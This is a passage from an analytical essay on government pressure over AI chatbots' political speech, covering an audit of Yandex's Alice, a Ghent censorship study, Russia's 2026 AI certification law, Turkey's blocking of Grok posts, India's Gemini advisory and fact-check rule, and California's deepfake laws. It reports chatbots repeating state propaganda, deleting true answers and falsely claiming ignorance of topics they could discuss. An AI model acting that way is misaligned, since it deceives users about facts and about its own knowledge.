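Russian-language training data may explain part of the pattern. DeepSeek's developer is Chinese and has no obvious reason to please Moscow, yet in Russian the model called the 2014 revolution in Ukraine a coup and described the invasion as a "special military operation". A model trained on a lot of Russian state media could pick up such phrases without anyone intending it. But that doesn't easily explain six answers out of seven from Alice, since the American models, asked the same questions in Russian, endorsed none of the narratives.

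Some of Alice's answers went well beyond biased wording. When asked in Russian whether Nazis run Ukraine, Alice replied that the country's whole political history since 2005 was a process of Nazis coming to power, whoever was president. In Ukrainian, it repeated a claim the Kremlin uses to justify the invasion, that there was a genocide in the Donbas before 2022.

The American chatbots had a milder fault. They sometimes presented an established fact as a matter of perspective, which Samokhodskyi calls "bothsidesism" and which is roughly what Fadeyev liked about ChatGPT. Each model did this in one to four of its 21 answers, or 5 to 19 per cent.

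### The answer that disappeared

Samokhodskyi also made a 17-second screen recording of Alice answering a question about whether the Bucha massacre was staged. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the question was in English and that Alice first answered correctly, then replaced its answer with a statement that it could not respond. Samokhodskyi's newspaper article, *I tested Russia's AI*, adds that the deleted text had correctly held Russian forces responsible.

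This looks like the work of an output filter, since the model was able to give the correct answer. The misinformation rationale can't explain the deletion, because the deleted answer was true, while false answers on the same subjects reached users in Russian. Public order doesn't explain it well either. If Russian officials feared that an accurate account of Bucha would hurt morale at home, the Russian answers would have needed blocking most.

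Samokhodskyi concludes that Yandex refuses to answer foreigners and gives Russian speakers disinformation. Yandex may instead have spent time shaping its answers in Russian, the language of nearly all its customers, and blocked the subject in other languages. Russian users would still get false answers, but this explanation doesn't require a plan to deceive foreigners.

The recording doesn't show who wanted the filter either. The project's methodology page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says its goal is "not to prove intent or infer causality". The newspaper article makes a stronger claim, calling the recording a "smoking gun" that shows Alice is programmed to hide the truth. Somebody presumably set up a filter that catches answers about Bucha. Kraynov's remarks suggest that the motive was to keep the service running, and a company with that motive will suppress true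 statements as readily as false ones if the state punishes both.

In other tests, Alice has claimed ignorance. In 2025 Thomas Kent, a professor at Columbia University, asked whether Russia is a democracy, and Alice said it didn't understand the topic, according to SAN's *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions*. When T-invariant asked about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel caught up in the state's campaign against LGBT material, Alice said it didn't know enough to answer. That was untrue, because indirect questions could get it to begin discussing the book before the filter stopped it.

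### Hard and soft censorship

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a much larger study from Ghent University, looked at people instead of narratives. Noels, Bied and colleagues prompted 14 models with "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. They analysed 156,486 responses, covering 2,371 people and the six official languages of the United Nations.

The researchers call refusals hard censorship and count three kinds: error messages, "canned" replies repeated word for word across different requests, and refusals the model generates. Error messages and canned replies suggest a filter outside the model, while generated refusals more likely come from training.

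Soft censorship means leaving something important out of an answer. There is no agreed list of what an answer about a politician should contain, so the researchers compared each model's answers with those of the other models. If at least 80 per cent of the others connected a person with a certain crime, for example, the researchers counted a model's failure to mention it as soft censorship. They applied the same rule to praise.

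Only 3.3 per cent of all responses were refusals, but the two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. Both refused most often about people born in Russia. They also gave canned replies, as did Baidu's model, though rarely; no other model did. This fits T-invariant's account of Russian developers relying on filters.

Differences between the two studies may explain why the Ghent result seems to conflict with the audit, in which Alice refused nothing in Russian. Noels and colleagues used model versions from around 2024, when Yandex was still openly avoiding difficult questions, and they tested YandexGPT, the underlying language model, rather than the Alice app. They also asked a more open question, and a company can prepare an official answer about Bucha more easily than one about every Russian politician, general and activist. Yandex may also have moved from silence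 to official answers between the two studies, as Sber did over Crimea, although nobody has asked the same questions at both dates.

The focus on people born in Russia, like other differences between home and foreign subjects, counts mainly against the misinformation rationale. The group includes both government figures and their opponents, and the totals don't show whether a model refused to discuss both or only the opponents. The data are public, so somebody could split the group and check.

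Chatbots made outside Russia can also be cautious about politics at home. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues say that it is often impossible to tell whether such behaviour is intentional, and that a model may sometimes refuse only because it lacks information about the person.

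The study's measure of soft censorship is less reliable than its count of refusals. YandexGPT omitted crimes more often than most models in English, but its answers were also shorter on average, which left less room to mention them. Most of the models used to set the 80 per cent standard are Western, so the method may overstate what Russian and Chinese models leave out.

### The law of July 2026

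Until 2026 Russia had no law specifically for AI developers, who had to follow general rules on content and personal data. On 26 July 2026 Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on support for the development of AI technologies. The law took effect on 1 September and covers "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The lawyers Kuteynikov and Popovets explain in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026) that this threshold includes some fairly small models that can run on local hardware.

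The law creates two kinds of official status. A "sovereign" model must be entirely Russian. A "national" model may use foreign open-source components, but a Russian company must develop it. Both must produce and store their answers in Russian data centres and pass a check that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

The values come from presidential decree No. 809. The list, as quoted in CNews' *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026), includes human rights and freedoms, mercy, justice and a strong family, as well as patriotism, service to the Fatherland and historical memory. Most governments would endorse nearly all of these, and a chatbot could respect them while criticising the government. The other half of the check, compliance with Russian law, is probably broader because the law bans false information about the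 army.

Vedomosti's *Испытательные лаборатории проверят духовность и нравственность ИИ* (2026) reports that the law doesn't require every model on the market to take the test. Developers need to pass only if they want the status and its benefits, such as state support and access to government data. Qualifying developers may also train their models on many copyrighted works without asking permission, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

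Few large developers are likely to turn these benefits down. Kuteynikov and Popovets name Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and the telecoms company MTS as the leaders, and say that all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. The government can also list sectors in which only sovereign or national models may operate. Models already in use there on 1 March 2027 can stay until September 2032 if their data remain in Russia. An industry organisation involved in the discussions has named education and public services as the first areas for the approved models. If the government reserves schools for them, a child could realistically get only one answer, as Ashmanov described.

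The law is nonetheless milder than the draft that the digital ministry published in March 2026. The table compares the two, based partly on two 2026 articles from www1.ru, *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* and *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*.

| Subject | March draft | Law signed in July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems in general | Large foundation models |
| Model categories | Sovereign, national and "trusted" | Sovereign and national |
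| National models | Made entirely in Russia, from Russian data | May build on foreign open-source models |
| Labels on AI content | Compulsory | Companies must let users add them |
| Liability for illegal answers | Developers, operators and service owners | Left to later rules |
| Foreign models | Restrictions | Left to later rules |

The March draft would also have required operators to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, as Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026) reports. Its liability article would have held developers responsible for illegal results they knew or should have known were possible, unless they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent them. T-invariant adds that the draft would have barred users from bypassing a model's controls, and that it did not clearly distinguish deliberate attempts to bypass them from ordinary curiosity.

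Lawyers, businesses and even organisations close to the government criticised the draft. In replacing it, the government gave up or postponed some of its strongest tools for controlling speech, which is slight evidence that such control is not its only aim. But it kept the test of models' answers, and it can still bring back liability through later rules.

### The draft rules of 27 November

The law left the details of the check to the government. On 27 November 2026 the digital ministry published draft rules, which it wants to take effect on 1 March 2027. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would carry out the check.

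A developer would first test its own model, then send the institute a description of the algorithms, components and training. It would have to give the institute unlimited access through the model's programming interface. Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* reports that the institute could send any number of questions on any subject. The institute would compare the replies with reference answers, partly by using other AI models as judges, according to the independent channel TV Rain.

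A model that passed the test would still need government approval. According to CNews, the developer then applies to the ministry, which checks the documents and sends the application to the security bodies for approval. A government commission makes the decision, and the ministry enters successful models in a public register. The ministry's summary doesn't give the grounds on which the security bodies could object, so a model could apparently give acceptable answers and still be rejected for reasons that outsiders never learn.

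The ministry calls the institute an independent laboratory, but the federal budget would pay for the testing. In August the plan was to use several accredited laboratories. Dmitry Galantsev, a lawyer, warned Vedomosti that vague criteria could lead to "selective application", and recommended competing laboratories with an appeals panel from outside the industry. The November draft lets developers contest a result but names a single institute.

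Officials and companies had also argued about whether to keep the test questions secret. Kommersant's sources said that the FSB, Russia's main security service, wanted them closed so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Businesses replied that a secret test would be unreasonably hard and would slow development. Both had a point. Developers can easily train a model on published questions, but if they don't know which subjects the test covers or what the pass mark is, they will probably block anything that looks risky.

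The draft would make the test partly transparent, since the questions would be updated and published, though no more than once a year. Researchers could then see which political subjects the state cares about, as they can from the categories in China's standard. China also limits how many permitted questions a model may refuse. Kommersant and TV Rain mention no such limit in the Russian draft, and without one a model might pass by refusing to answer.

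### The argument for cultural sovereignty

The digital ministry's official reason for the test is to make AI services safer and help Russian technology develop, not to combat misinformation or protect public order. Putin gave a more ambitious defence at a conference on 26 November, the day before the draft rules appeared. According to Vedomosti, he said that models trained on foreign values can pass them unnoticed to millions of people, and that Russia must therefore control the safety, quality and behaviour of its own models. Kommersant reported that he called this a matter of "the sovereignty of our thinking".

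Part of the argument is about dependence. The newspaper Argumenty i Fakty quotes Putin recalling foreign partners who "simply left", which put Russian businesses in difficulty. He warned that somebody abroad could press a button and stop everything from working. After the sanctions of 2022 this is a practical concern, and any government whose schools and offices ran on a rival's software would probably share it.

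The argument about values also has credible support. Noels and colleagues recommend a greater variety of models from different regions and ideologies, because a few dominant models could narrow what everybody reads. On the other side, Samokhodskyi similarly worries that Russian and Chinese chatbots will shape what Europeans believe about the war. The experiments on political persuasion described earlier suggest that these fears have some basis.

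Putin's own evidence was weaker. He cited "subliminal learning", in which one language model passes its traits to another of similar design through training data. This doesn't show that a model's values pass to the people who use it.

If the danger is hidden influence between models, the law still allows the most obvious route for it, which is building on a foreign model. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights (the learned numbers) of a Chinese Qwen model, and that T-Bank and MTS also build on Qwen. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 notes that Chinese developers must follow China's "core socialist values", which may differ from Russian values as much as Western ones do. The simplest explanation for the exception is that Russia lacks the chips to do without foreign models. A government can make that compromise and still be sincere, but the compromise suggests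 that foreign values worry it less than the speech implied.

The state has milder ways to protect a culture, which weakens the case that the test is necessary. It could pay for better Russian training data, which Putin also proposed. He also suggested preinstalling Russian AI apps on devices so that people could choose between them and foreign ones, and said that Russia shouldn't impose excessive bans. But that choice is limited, because most popular foreign chatbots don't work from Russian internet addresses, and T-invariant reports that people usually reach them through VPNs, which are getting harder to use.

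The most serious difficulty is that a concern for values doesn't justify false answers about facts. A Russian chatbot might reasonably reflect Russian views on marriage, religion or children's duties to their parents, but who killed the people in Bucha is a question of fact. A state could teach patriotism and still let a chatbot report what UN investigators found, perhaps along with the Defence Ministry's denial.

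### Whether the test would correct official falsehoods

If the state cared about accuracy, Alice's answer about Nazis should have troubled it more than Alice's silence did. None of the 2024 complaints was about a chatbot repeating a false official claim, and no Russian authority is known to have told a company to correct such an answer. This isn't conclusive, because officials may speak to companies privately and had little wish to agree with the Ukrainian whose audit exposed Alice's answers.

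The audit can't show whether Alice treats falsehoods evenly, because all seven narratives favour Russia. A fair comparison also needs falsehoods that favour Ukraine, such as the "Ghost of Kyiv", a pilot said to have shot down several Russian aircraft in the first days of the war. Ukraine's air force later admitted he was a legend. If Alice debunks that story but endorses the claim that Bucha was staged, it is applying different standards to the two sides. If it endorses both, it is more likely to be bad at checking facts.

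The published test questions will allow a similar check on the state. Many of them may show nothing, because a question about the Ghost of Kyiv has the same answer whether the examiner wants accuracy or loyalty. The useful questions are those on which the official account is wrong, such as how the cruiser Moskva was lost. An examiner who wanted accuracy would accept that missiles sank the ship, while one protecting the Defence Ministry's story of a fire would mark that answer wrong or avoid the subject.

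The reference answers matter more for this than the questions, and it isn't clear that the institute would have to publish them too. If it publishes only the questions, researchers could still ask the approved models those questions and see which answers the state has allowed. That would be less precise, because a model can pass the test while getting some questions wrong.

There is some reason to expect the test to favor the official account. The institute must check compliance with Russian law, and an examiner who marked an accurate answer about Bucha as correct would be approving a statement that courts have imprisoned people for making. The government could remove this conflict by telling the institute to judge factual answers on the evidence, but it would then be certifying chatbots that make statements its citizens are forbidden to make.

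## Turkey, India and California: stated reasons before the courts

Russia has not started its state test of chatbots, so no judge has had to decide whether the reasons for it are good. Judges in Turkey, India and California have ruled on restrictions that affect what AI can say about politicians or what people can make with it. A Turkish court approved a prosecutor's request against the chatbot Grok. Judges in India and California heard both sides and struck the rules down, although those governments had a better case than Russia has.

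### Turkey's order against Grok

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. On 6 July 2025 xAI announced new hidden instructions for Grok, which reportedly allowed politically incorrect statements if it could support them, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*. Users in Turkey then got it to write vulgar replies about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the Prophet Muhammad and Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Grok drew complaints elsewhere too, and was removing posts accused of praising Adolf Hitler, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025).

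On 9 July the Ankara Chief Public Prosecutor's Office announced that it had asked a court to act over Grok's "offensive statements regarding Atatürk, our President, and our Prophet". The resulting order covered 50 posts, though many reports called it a ban on Grok. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security* reports that X deleted some of the posts and hid the rest from users in Turkey. The chatbot kept working, and Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) quotes its answer to a question about the decision.

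The court used Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, which lets a judge block content to protect life and property, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. Insult is not on that list, but insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, so the prosecutor could have argued that blocking the posts would prevent crime. The order instead cited national security and public order. Yurtsever (2025), writing from a lawyer's point of view in *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey*, notes that it relied on public order even though the actual complaint came from the criminal law on insults.

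### Whether anyone showed a danger

In the statement as Bianet quotes it, the prosecutor mentions offence but not disorder. The order itself probably gives little further reasoning. *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, a study by İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression association that collects blocking decisions, found that in almost all the 2025 decisions it examined, judges had copied the wording of the law without connecting the content to any danger.

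Turkey's Constitutional Court has required more than that since 2019. A judge may use Article 8/A only for an obvious violation that plainly threatens public order, and must explain how the content would cause the harm. İFÖD counted 1,388 decisions from 2020 to the end of 2025 and found that lower-court judges had applied this standard in none of them. İFÖD's founders are suing Turkey over such orders in Strasbourg, so they aren't neutral, but they give the court, number and date for many of the decisions.

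The prosecutor could have made a real argument about disorder. On 30 June 2025, nine days before the order, a crowd gathered near the Istanbul office of the satirical magazine LeMan over a cartoon it believed showed Muhammad, and clashed with police. An official might sincerely have feared the same reaction to Grok's replies about the Prophet. That fear would not justify blocking the replies about Erdoğan, and a judge who had to give reasons would have had to consider the two sets of replies separately. xAI said at the time that it was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to stop Grok from posting hate speech. The court could have waited a day or two to see whether that was enough.

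Judges can write properly reasoned decisions under Article 8/A when they want to. In September 2025 an Ankara judge blocked 50 profiles that had shared footage of a stabbing, and explained briefly how such images could harm children. Three months later an Istanbul judge lifted a block on the whole of Armut.com, a services website, because the offending content was a single advertisement and blocking that page would have been enough. İFÖD points out that a commercially powerful company won that argument, while political critics seldom do.

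### How security replaced reputation

The strongest evidence of pretext in Turkey comes from a change in the law. Politicians and businesspeople used to get unwelcome news removed under Article 9, which protected personal rights, including reputation. The Constitutional Court annulled it. İFÖD found that in 2025 the same kinds of people were getting the same kinds of stories blocked under Article 8/A, on the grounds that they threatened national security and public order. The blocked stories included allegations of bribery and fake diplomas, and reports of an expensive wedding in the family of the president's communications director.

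A judge in Edirne blocked 327 items about a businessman whom the press had linked to illegal gambling. The request cited violations of personality rights and private life, but the judge granted it on grounds of national security, public order and public health. As with the American census question, the record contains both the original reason and the one that replaced it.

Article 8/A decisions rose from 71 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, and the number of blocked addresses rose from 828 to more than 6,300. The end of Article 9 explains only part of the increase. In March 2025 police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival, and large protests followed. Between then and the end of April, the authorities blocked 985 X accounts. A government facing street protests may well fear violence, but two of the accounts had no followers and five had fewer than ten, which suggests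 that nobody had assessed how much danger each one posed.

Turkish courts have also treated Grok much as they treat newspapers. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reports a count by the monitoring group Expression Interrupted. This count is separate from the 50 insulting posts.

| When blocked | Grok posts | What they were about |
|---|---|---|
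| February 2025 | 4 | A deputy minister's relative allegedly given a civil service job without the required exam |
| December 2025 | 3 | Alleged stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister |
| March 2026 | 3 | An allegedly irregular appointment at Recep Tayyip Erdoğan University |
| August 2026 | 2 | Alleged fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of a pro-government member of parliament |

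These posts make the July 2025 order look worse. None of them seems to have been vulgar or about religion, and it is hard to see how a disputed exam threatens national security. If the allegations were false, the natural reason to give was misinformation, but citing public order spares officials from having to prove the allegations false. The December order also covered 177 news reports, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*, so Grok was probably repeating what journalists had already published.

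### Turkey in late 2026

A Turkish court ordered Grok's entire X account blocked in September 2025, again on national security and public order grounds. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reported that X had not carried out the order. It was still unenforced in August 2026.

Parliament has meanwhile reduced the judges' role. Law No. 7590, passed in July 2026, lets the Cybersecurity Presidency, an agency that reports to Erdoğan, order emergency "measures", which the law doesn't define, before a judge reviews them. Companies have two hours to comply, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey gives presidential cybersecurity agency power to order internet measures*. The agency has 24 hours to send its decision to a judge, who has 48 hours to rule. In October, journalists, academics and rights campaigners gathered outside the Constitutional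 Court to ask it to suspend and annul the rules on blocking, according to Bianet's *AYM önünde “sansüre hayır” çağrısı* (2026).

The Constitutional Court is the best hope for an independent check in Turkey, but it works slowly and lower courts often ignore it. On 30 September 2026 an Istanbul judge blocked the news site T24 under Article 8/A for alleged "LGBTI+ propaganda". T24 said it had lost almost all its income and asked the Constitutional Court to lift the block while the case was pending. Bianet's *T24 sansürü* (2026) reports that the Court refused because it saw no serious danger to the applicant's life or physical or moral integrity. A blocked newspaper will rarely meet that test. In another case, the Court had to remind lower-court judges that their job is to undo the violations it finds, not to question its rulings, according to Bianet's *AYM, erişim engellerine ilişkin ihlal kararı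 uygulanmayınca ikinci kez ihlal kararı verdi* (2026).

The orders so far have targeted individual posts and accounts. But Yurtsever explains that a bill introduced in late 2025 would treat a person who directs an AI system to produce illegal speech as the main offender, and in some cases increase the penalty for developers whose design or training made the offence possible. A developer facing that risk would have good reason to train its model to avoid Turkish politics.

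### India: Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist, and mentioned his party's Hindu nationalism and its treatment of dissent and religious minorities. It was far more cautious when asked the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior IT minister, said the answer about Modi broke India's rules for internet platforms and several provisions of the criminal code. Google said it had fixed the problem and that Gemini wasn't always reliable on current events.

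In an advisory on 1 March, the IT ministry told platforms to make sure their AI models did not produce unlawful content, show bias or threaten the integrity of elections, and to label material that could be used as a deepfake. The ministry also said companies needed the government's explicit permission to offer "unreliable" or under-tested models to Indian users.

The complaint about bias had some substance. The questions about Modi, Trump and Zelensky differed in little but the leader's name, and Gemini treated the leaders differently. An Indian general election was also weeks away. But the ministry published no evidence that Gemini's answer had misled voters or was likely to cause trouble, and the answer mostly reported what critics had said. The permission requirement was also far too broad, since every language model is unreliable to some extent, and it would have made companies seek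 approval from a government that their chatbots might criticise.

After protests from start-ups, Chandrasekhar said the requirement was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March, before any court had ruled on the advisory, the ministry replaced it with one that kept the labels but dropped the need for permission. The quick retreat is weak evidence against a determined plan to censor chatbots, although the advisory may already have made Google more cautious. On 12 March the company said it was limiting Gemini's answers about elections in India, but it was doing the same in other countries holding elections, so the advisory may not have been the cause.

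### India's fact-check unit

The rule that Chandrasekhar cited against Gemini was already before the courts for a different reason. In April 2023 the central government had amended it to let one of its own units identify online content about government business as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that knowingly left such content up risked losing its protection from liability for what users post. The rule didn't mention AI, but it would have applied to a chatbot's answer posted on a social network as it did to a user's own words.

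The government offered one of the more reasonable versions of the misinformation rationale. It argued that false stories about its policies can do real damage, for instance by sending people to claim a benefit that doesn't exist, and that it knows best what its policies are. It also said that a platform could keep a flagged post and add a disclaimer, and that the courts would make the final decision on what was false.

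Kunal Kamra, a comedian who makes fun of the government, challenged the rule along with the Editors Guild of India and others. On 31 January 2024 two judges of the Bombay High Court split on the case. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck the rule down, but Justice Neela Gokhale would have kept it because she thought it covered only deliberate falsehoods, not satire or criticism, and saw no reason to presume that officials would be biased just because the government appointed them. A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, agreed with Patel on 20 September. The Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024) made the result final six days later.

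BOOM's *Bombay HC Strikes Down Centres Plan For Fact-Check Unit* (2024) reports that Chandurkar found the rule vague because it left "fake or false or misleading" undefined. "Misleading" is the worst of the three words, since an accurate figure can mislead without context, and every political argument leaves something out. He also found that the rule went beyond the law under which the ministry had made it.

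The most important objection for AI is that the state would have judged the truth of claims about itself. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) points out that the unit would have worked under the central government and probably consisted entirely of its appointees. The rule protected only the central government in this way, so a false story about a hospital, a company or an opposition-run state government could spread without the unit's attention. If false information online is dangerous, it is odd to build a special remedy only for falsehoods about the central government. This uneven standard was in the text of the rule, so the judges didn't need to wait for biased enforcement.

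Gokhale replied that nobody should assume bias in advance, which is a fair point about individuals. But even an honest official in the unit would have depended on other officials for the facts, and would have had to contradict them to clear a true but critical story. Russian courts that check claims about the army against the Defence Ministry's statements have a far more extreme version of this problem.

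According to BOOM, Chandurkar also rejected the idea behind the rule, holding that citizens have no right to receive only true information and that the government has no duty to make sure they do. Much like the international treaty, India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, including public order and defamation but not falsehood.

On proportionality, Patel and Chandurkar found too few safeguards against abuse. A platform gains almost nothing by defending one user's post and could lose its legal protection over it, so it would usually delete the post rather than add a disclaimer. The government also already had a milder remedy. Its Press Information Bureau had been publishing fact-checks since 2019, which did not require platforms to remove anything. Journalists had complained that some of these checks were little more than official denials, which weakened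 the case for a stronger system.

The government's conduct during the case also makes the rule look less urgent. It promised the court that it would not set up the unit while the judges considered the case, and judges recorded extensions of that promise 11 times, according to the Supreme Court of India (2024). Then, on 20 March 2024, it formally established the unit, a month before voting began in the general election. JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024) reports that the Supreme Court suspended the unit the next day. The timing is consistent with either a fear of false stories during the campaign or a wish to control the campaign. The Bombay judges didn't have to decide between these explanations, because the rule was invalid under both.

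Sinha (2024) wrote in *Sanity Prevails as Bombay High Court Strikes Down India Government's Fact Check* that the ruling closed the matter "at least for now". The government could still appeal to the Supreme Court, which had suspended the fact-check unit in March 2024 without deciding whether the rule was valid.

### India's 2026 rules on synthetic media

India's next attempt avoided the feature that had led a court to strike down the fact-check unit. In February 2026 the IT ministry amended the same platform rules to cover "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic images, audio and video created or altered by computer. Companies must label such material clearly and embed data showing its origin, and large social networks must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answer. The amendment exempts ordinary editing.

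A label shows viewers that a machine made the video without requiring an official to decide whether its political message is true. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of the image. The ministry dropped that requirement after companies objected, so a satirist can still make a watchable video. On both points, the rules come much closer to passing the necessity test than the March 2024 advisory did.

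The same amendment also cut the time platforms have to remove content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. Fast removal is useful against a faked video of a riot, but three hours gives a platform little time to check whether an order is lawful, so it will normally obey.

India also has a separate power, Section 69A of its Information Technology Act, to block content on grounds that include national security and public order. In March 2026 X told some users that it had blocked their posts after a legal demand from the IT ministry, and that legal restrictions prevented it from saying more, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). A user who doesn't know the reason for an order can't easily argue that it is false. The government's proposed fact-check rule was public, so Kamra could challenge it before the government used it to remove any jokes.

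### California's two deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of presidential candidate Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Musk shared the video without saying that it was a parody. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal and that he would soon sign a bill to make it so. He signed two such bills on 17 September.

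| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to obey | Large online platforms | People and organisations that distribute election material |
| Main duty | Remove or label certain deceptive AI content about elections | Not to distribute such content with malice near an election |
| Why the judge rejected it | Conflict with a federal law on platforms | Violation of free speech |

The legislature had a real concern. In its findings for AB 2839, it warned of a false image of a candidate accepting a bribe, a fake video of an elections official saying that voting machines are not secure, and a cloned voice telling millions of voters that their polling place had moved. Something similar had already happened in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A person who stays home because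 of a fake call loses a vote, which is a more concrete harm than a vague threat to social stability. The law applied mainly to the 120 days before an election, when a correction might come too late.

### Two rulings on different grounds

Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the laws. X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee also sued, and the federal court in Sacramento combined the cases as *Kohls v. Bonta*. On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez suspended nearly all of AB 2839. He left one part about audio recordings in force, according to the docket on PacerMonitor.

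Mendez accepted that the state had a valid interest in honest elections, but American law requires a restriction based on the content of political speech to be the least restrictive way to protect that interest. AB 2839 went well beyond fake polling places and covered content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, which is the aim of most political satire. Parody was legal only with a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. Mendez said the state could rely on milder remedies, such as replies from other speakers and existing defamation laws.

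He struck the law down for good on 29 August 2025. He acknowledged that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity", according to The Washington Times (2025), but held that the state could not use censorship to deal with them.

The court struck down AB 2655 on a different basis. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that the law conflicts with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act (1996), which generally prevents states from holding platforms liable for what their users post. The plaintiffs had also argued that the law would "severely chill important political speech", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports, but Mendez never decided that point. According to a court filing published by Alliance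 Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group that took part in the case, he did not need to reach the constitutional claims because California agreed not to enforce the law against any provider of an online service.

People who cite both rulings as victories for free speech therefore overstate the one on AB 2655. The court decided that case on which level of government may regulate platforms, so it would have ruled the same way even if the law had been perfectly designed to protect voters. The basis for the ruling, Section 230, may not help AI companies much either, because it protects a service from liability for content that somebody else provided, and a chatbot's answer is arguably the company's own.

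After the hearing on AB 2655, Newsom's office said it was still convinced that "commonsense labeling requirements" were important for elections, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news outlet. In August 2026, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents Kohls, shared an article describing the rulings as a "rout for the state". By then, both laws had been unenforceable for about a year.

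### A law that failed without being a pretext

Governor Newsom's posts are the best evidence that California had a hidden purpose. Newsom, a Democrat, saw a video mocking the Democratic candidate and promised to make such videos illegal. Taken alone, his promise looks like a wish to punish critics.

Legislators introduced both bills in February 2024, five months before Kohls made the video, so the video cannot have been the original reason for them. Their text also protects candidates of every party, so a Republican in California could have used it against a fake made by Democrats. Nobody can say whether officials would have enforced AB 2839 evenly, because Mendez stopped them after 15 days.

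The text has one suspicious gap. It banned fake videos that made a candidate look bad but generally allowed flattering ones, such as a fake of the candidate rescuing a child from a fire, although these could mislead just as many voters. In Kagan's terms, the law was underinclusive. But the gap favours politicians as a group over their critics, not one party over another. Legislators may have found it easier to imagine being harmed by a fake than helped by one, which is a self-interested blind spot but falls well short of a plan to silence the opposition.

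AB 2839 is therefore best understood as a good-faith law that restricted too much. Mendez's milder remedies aren't perfect either. Two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a party leader discussed how to rig the vote. Legal limits on campaigning at the time made it harder to rebut. A narrower law against fakes about when, where and how to vote would address the most serious danger without restricting Kohls. It would also resemble the election rules that Khan accepts, which are limited to the integrity of the vote.

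### What judges can add

The Turkish order shows that a judge's approval offers little protection when it comes without reasons. Judges of this kind normally decide from documents, without hearing from the person whose words they are blocking, and İFÖD found that the authorities often don't send that person the decision. Someone who is told only "national security and public order" can't show that the posts were harmless, because nobody has said what harm they were supposed to do. In *Kohls* and *Kamra*, lawyers for the state had to explain the danger in public, so anyone could compare their arguments with the text of the rule and the dates on which officials acted.

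The outcome also depends on who bears the burden of proof. California could show that deepfakes were a danger in general, but it lost because restricting a labelled parody required more than that. If Mendez had asked Kohls to prove that the video could never mislead anyone, California would have won. Turkey's Constitutional Court also puts the burden on the authorities, but lower courts there have kept approving orders that don't meet the standard, whereas American officials stopped enforcing the law when a judge told them to.

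Judges are also well placed to consider less restrictive measures, because people who challenge a rule have every reason to suggest them. A judge in the Grok case could have asked why 50 posts needed blocking when xAI was already removing offensive ones, or whether a warning would be enough for the posts about Erdoğan. The Armut.com decision shows that a Turkish judge can ask such a question and unblock a whole website within days.

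This kind of review requires a rule or an order to challenge. Kamra challenged a published regulation, and Kohls challenged two statutes. When Gemini refused to answer an Indian voter's questions about the 2024 election, the voter had only a company's decision to be cautious to object to, and the advisory that might have encouraged that decision was gone within two weeks.

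## Models from American companies that decline to criticise restrictive governments

Google's caution about the Indian election followed a government advisory. American models have also refused to criticise the rulers of China, Thailand and Cambodia, but there is no public evidence that those governments asked for this. These refusals show a limit of the even-enforcement test, which takes unequal treatment as a sign of motive. The treatment here is very unequal, but Google and Meta have no obvious reason to protect the king of Cambodia.

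### Ten models and ten places

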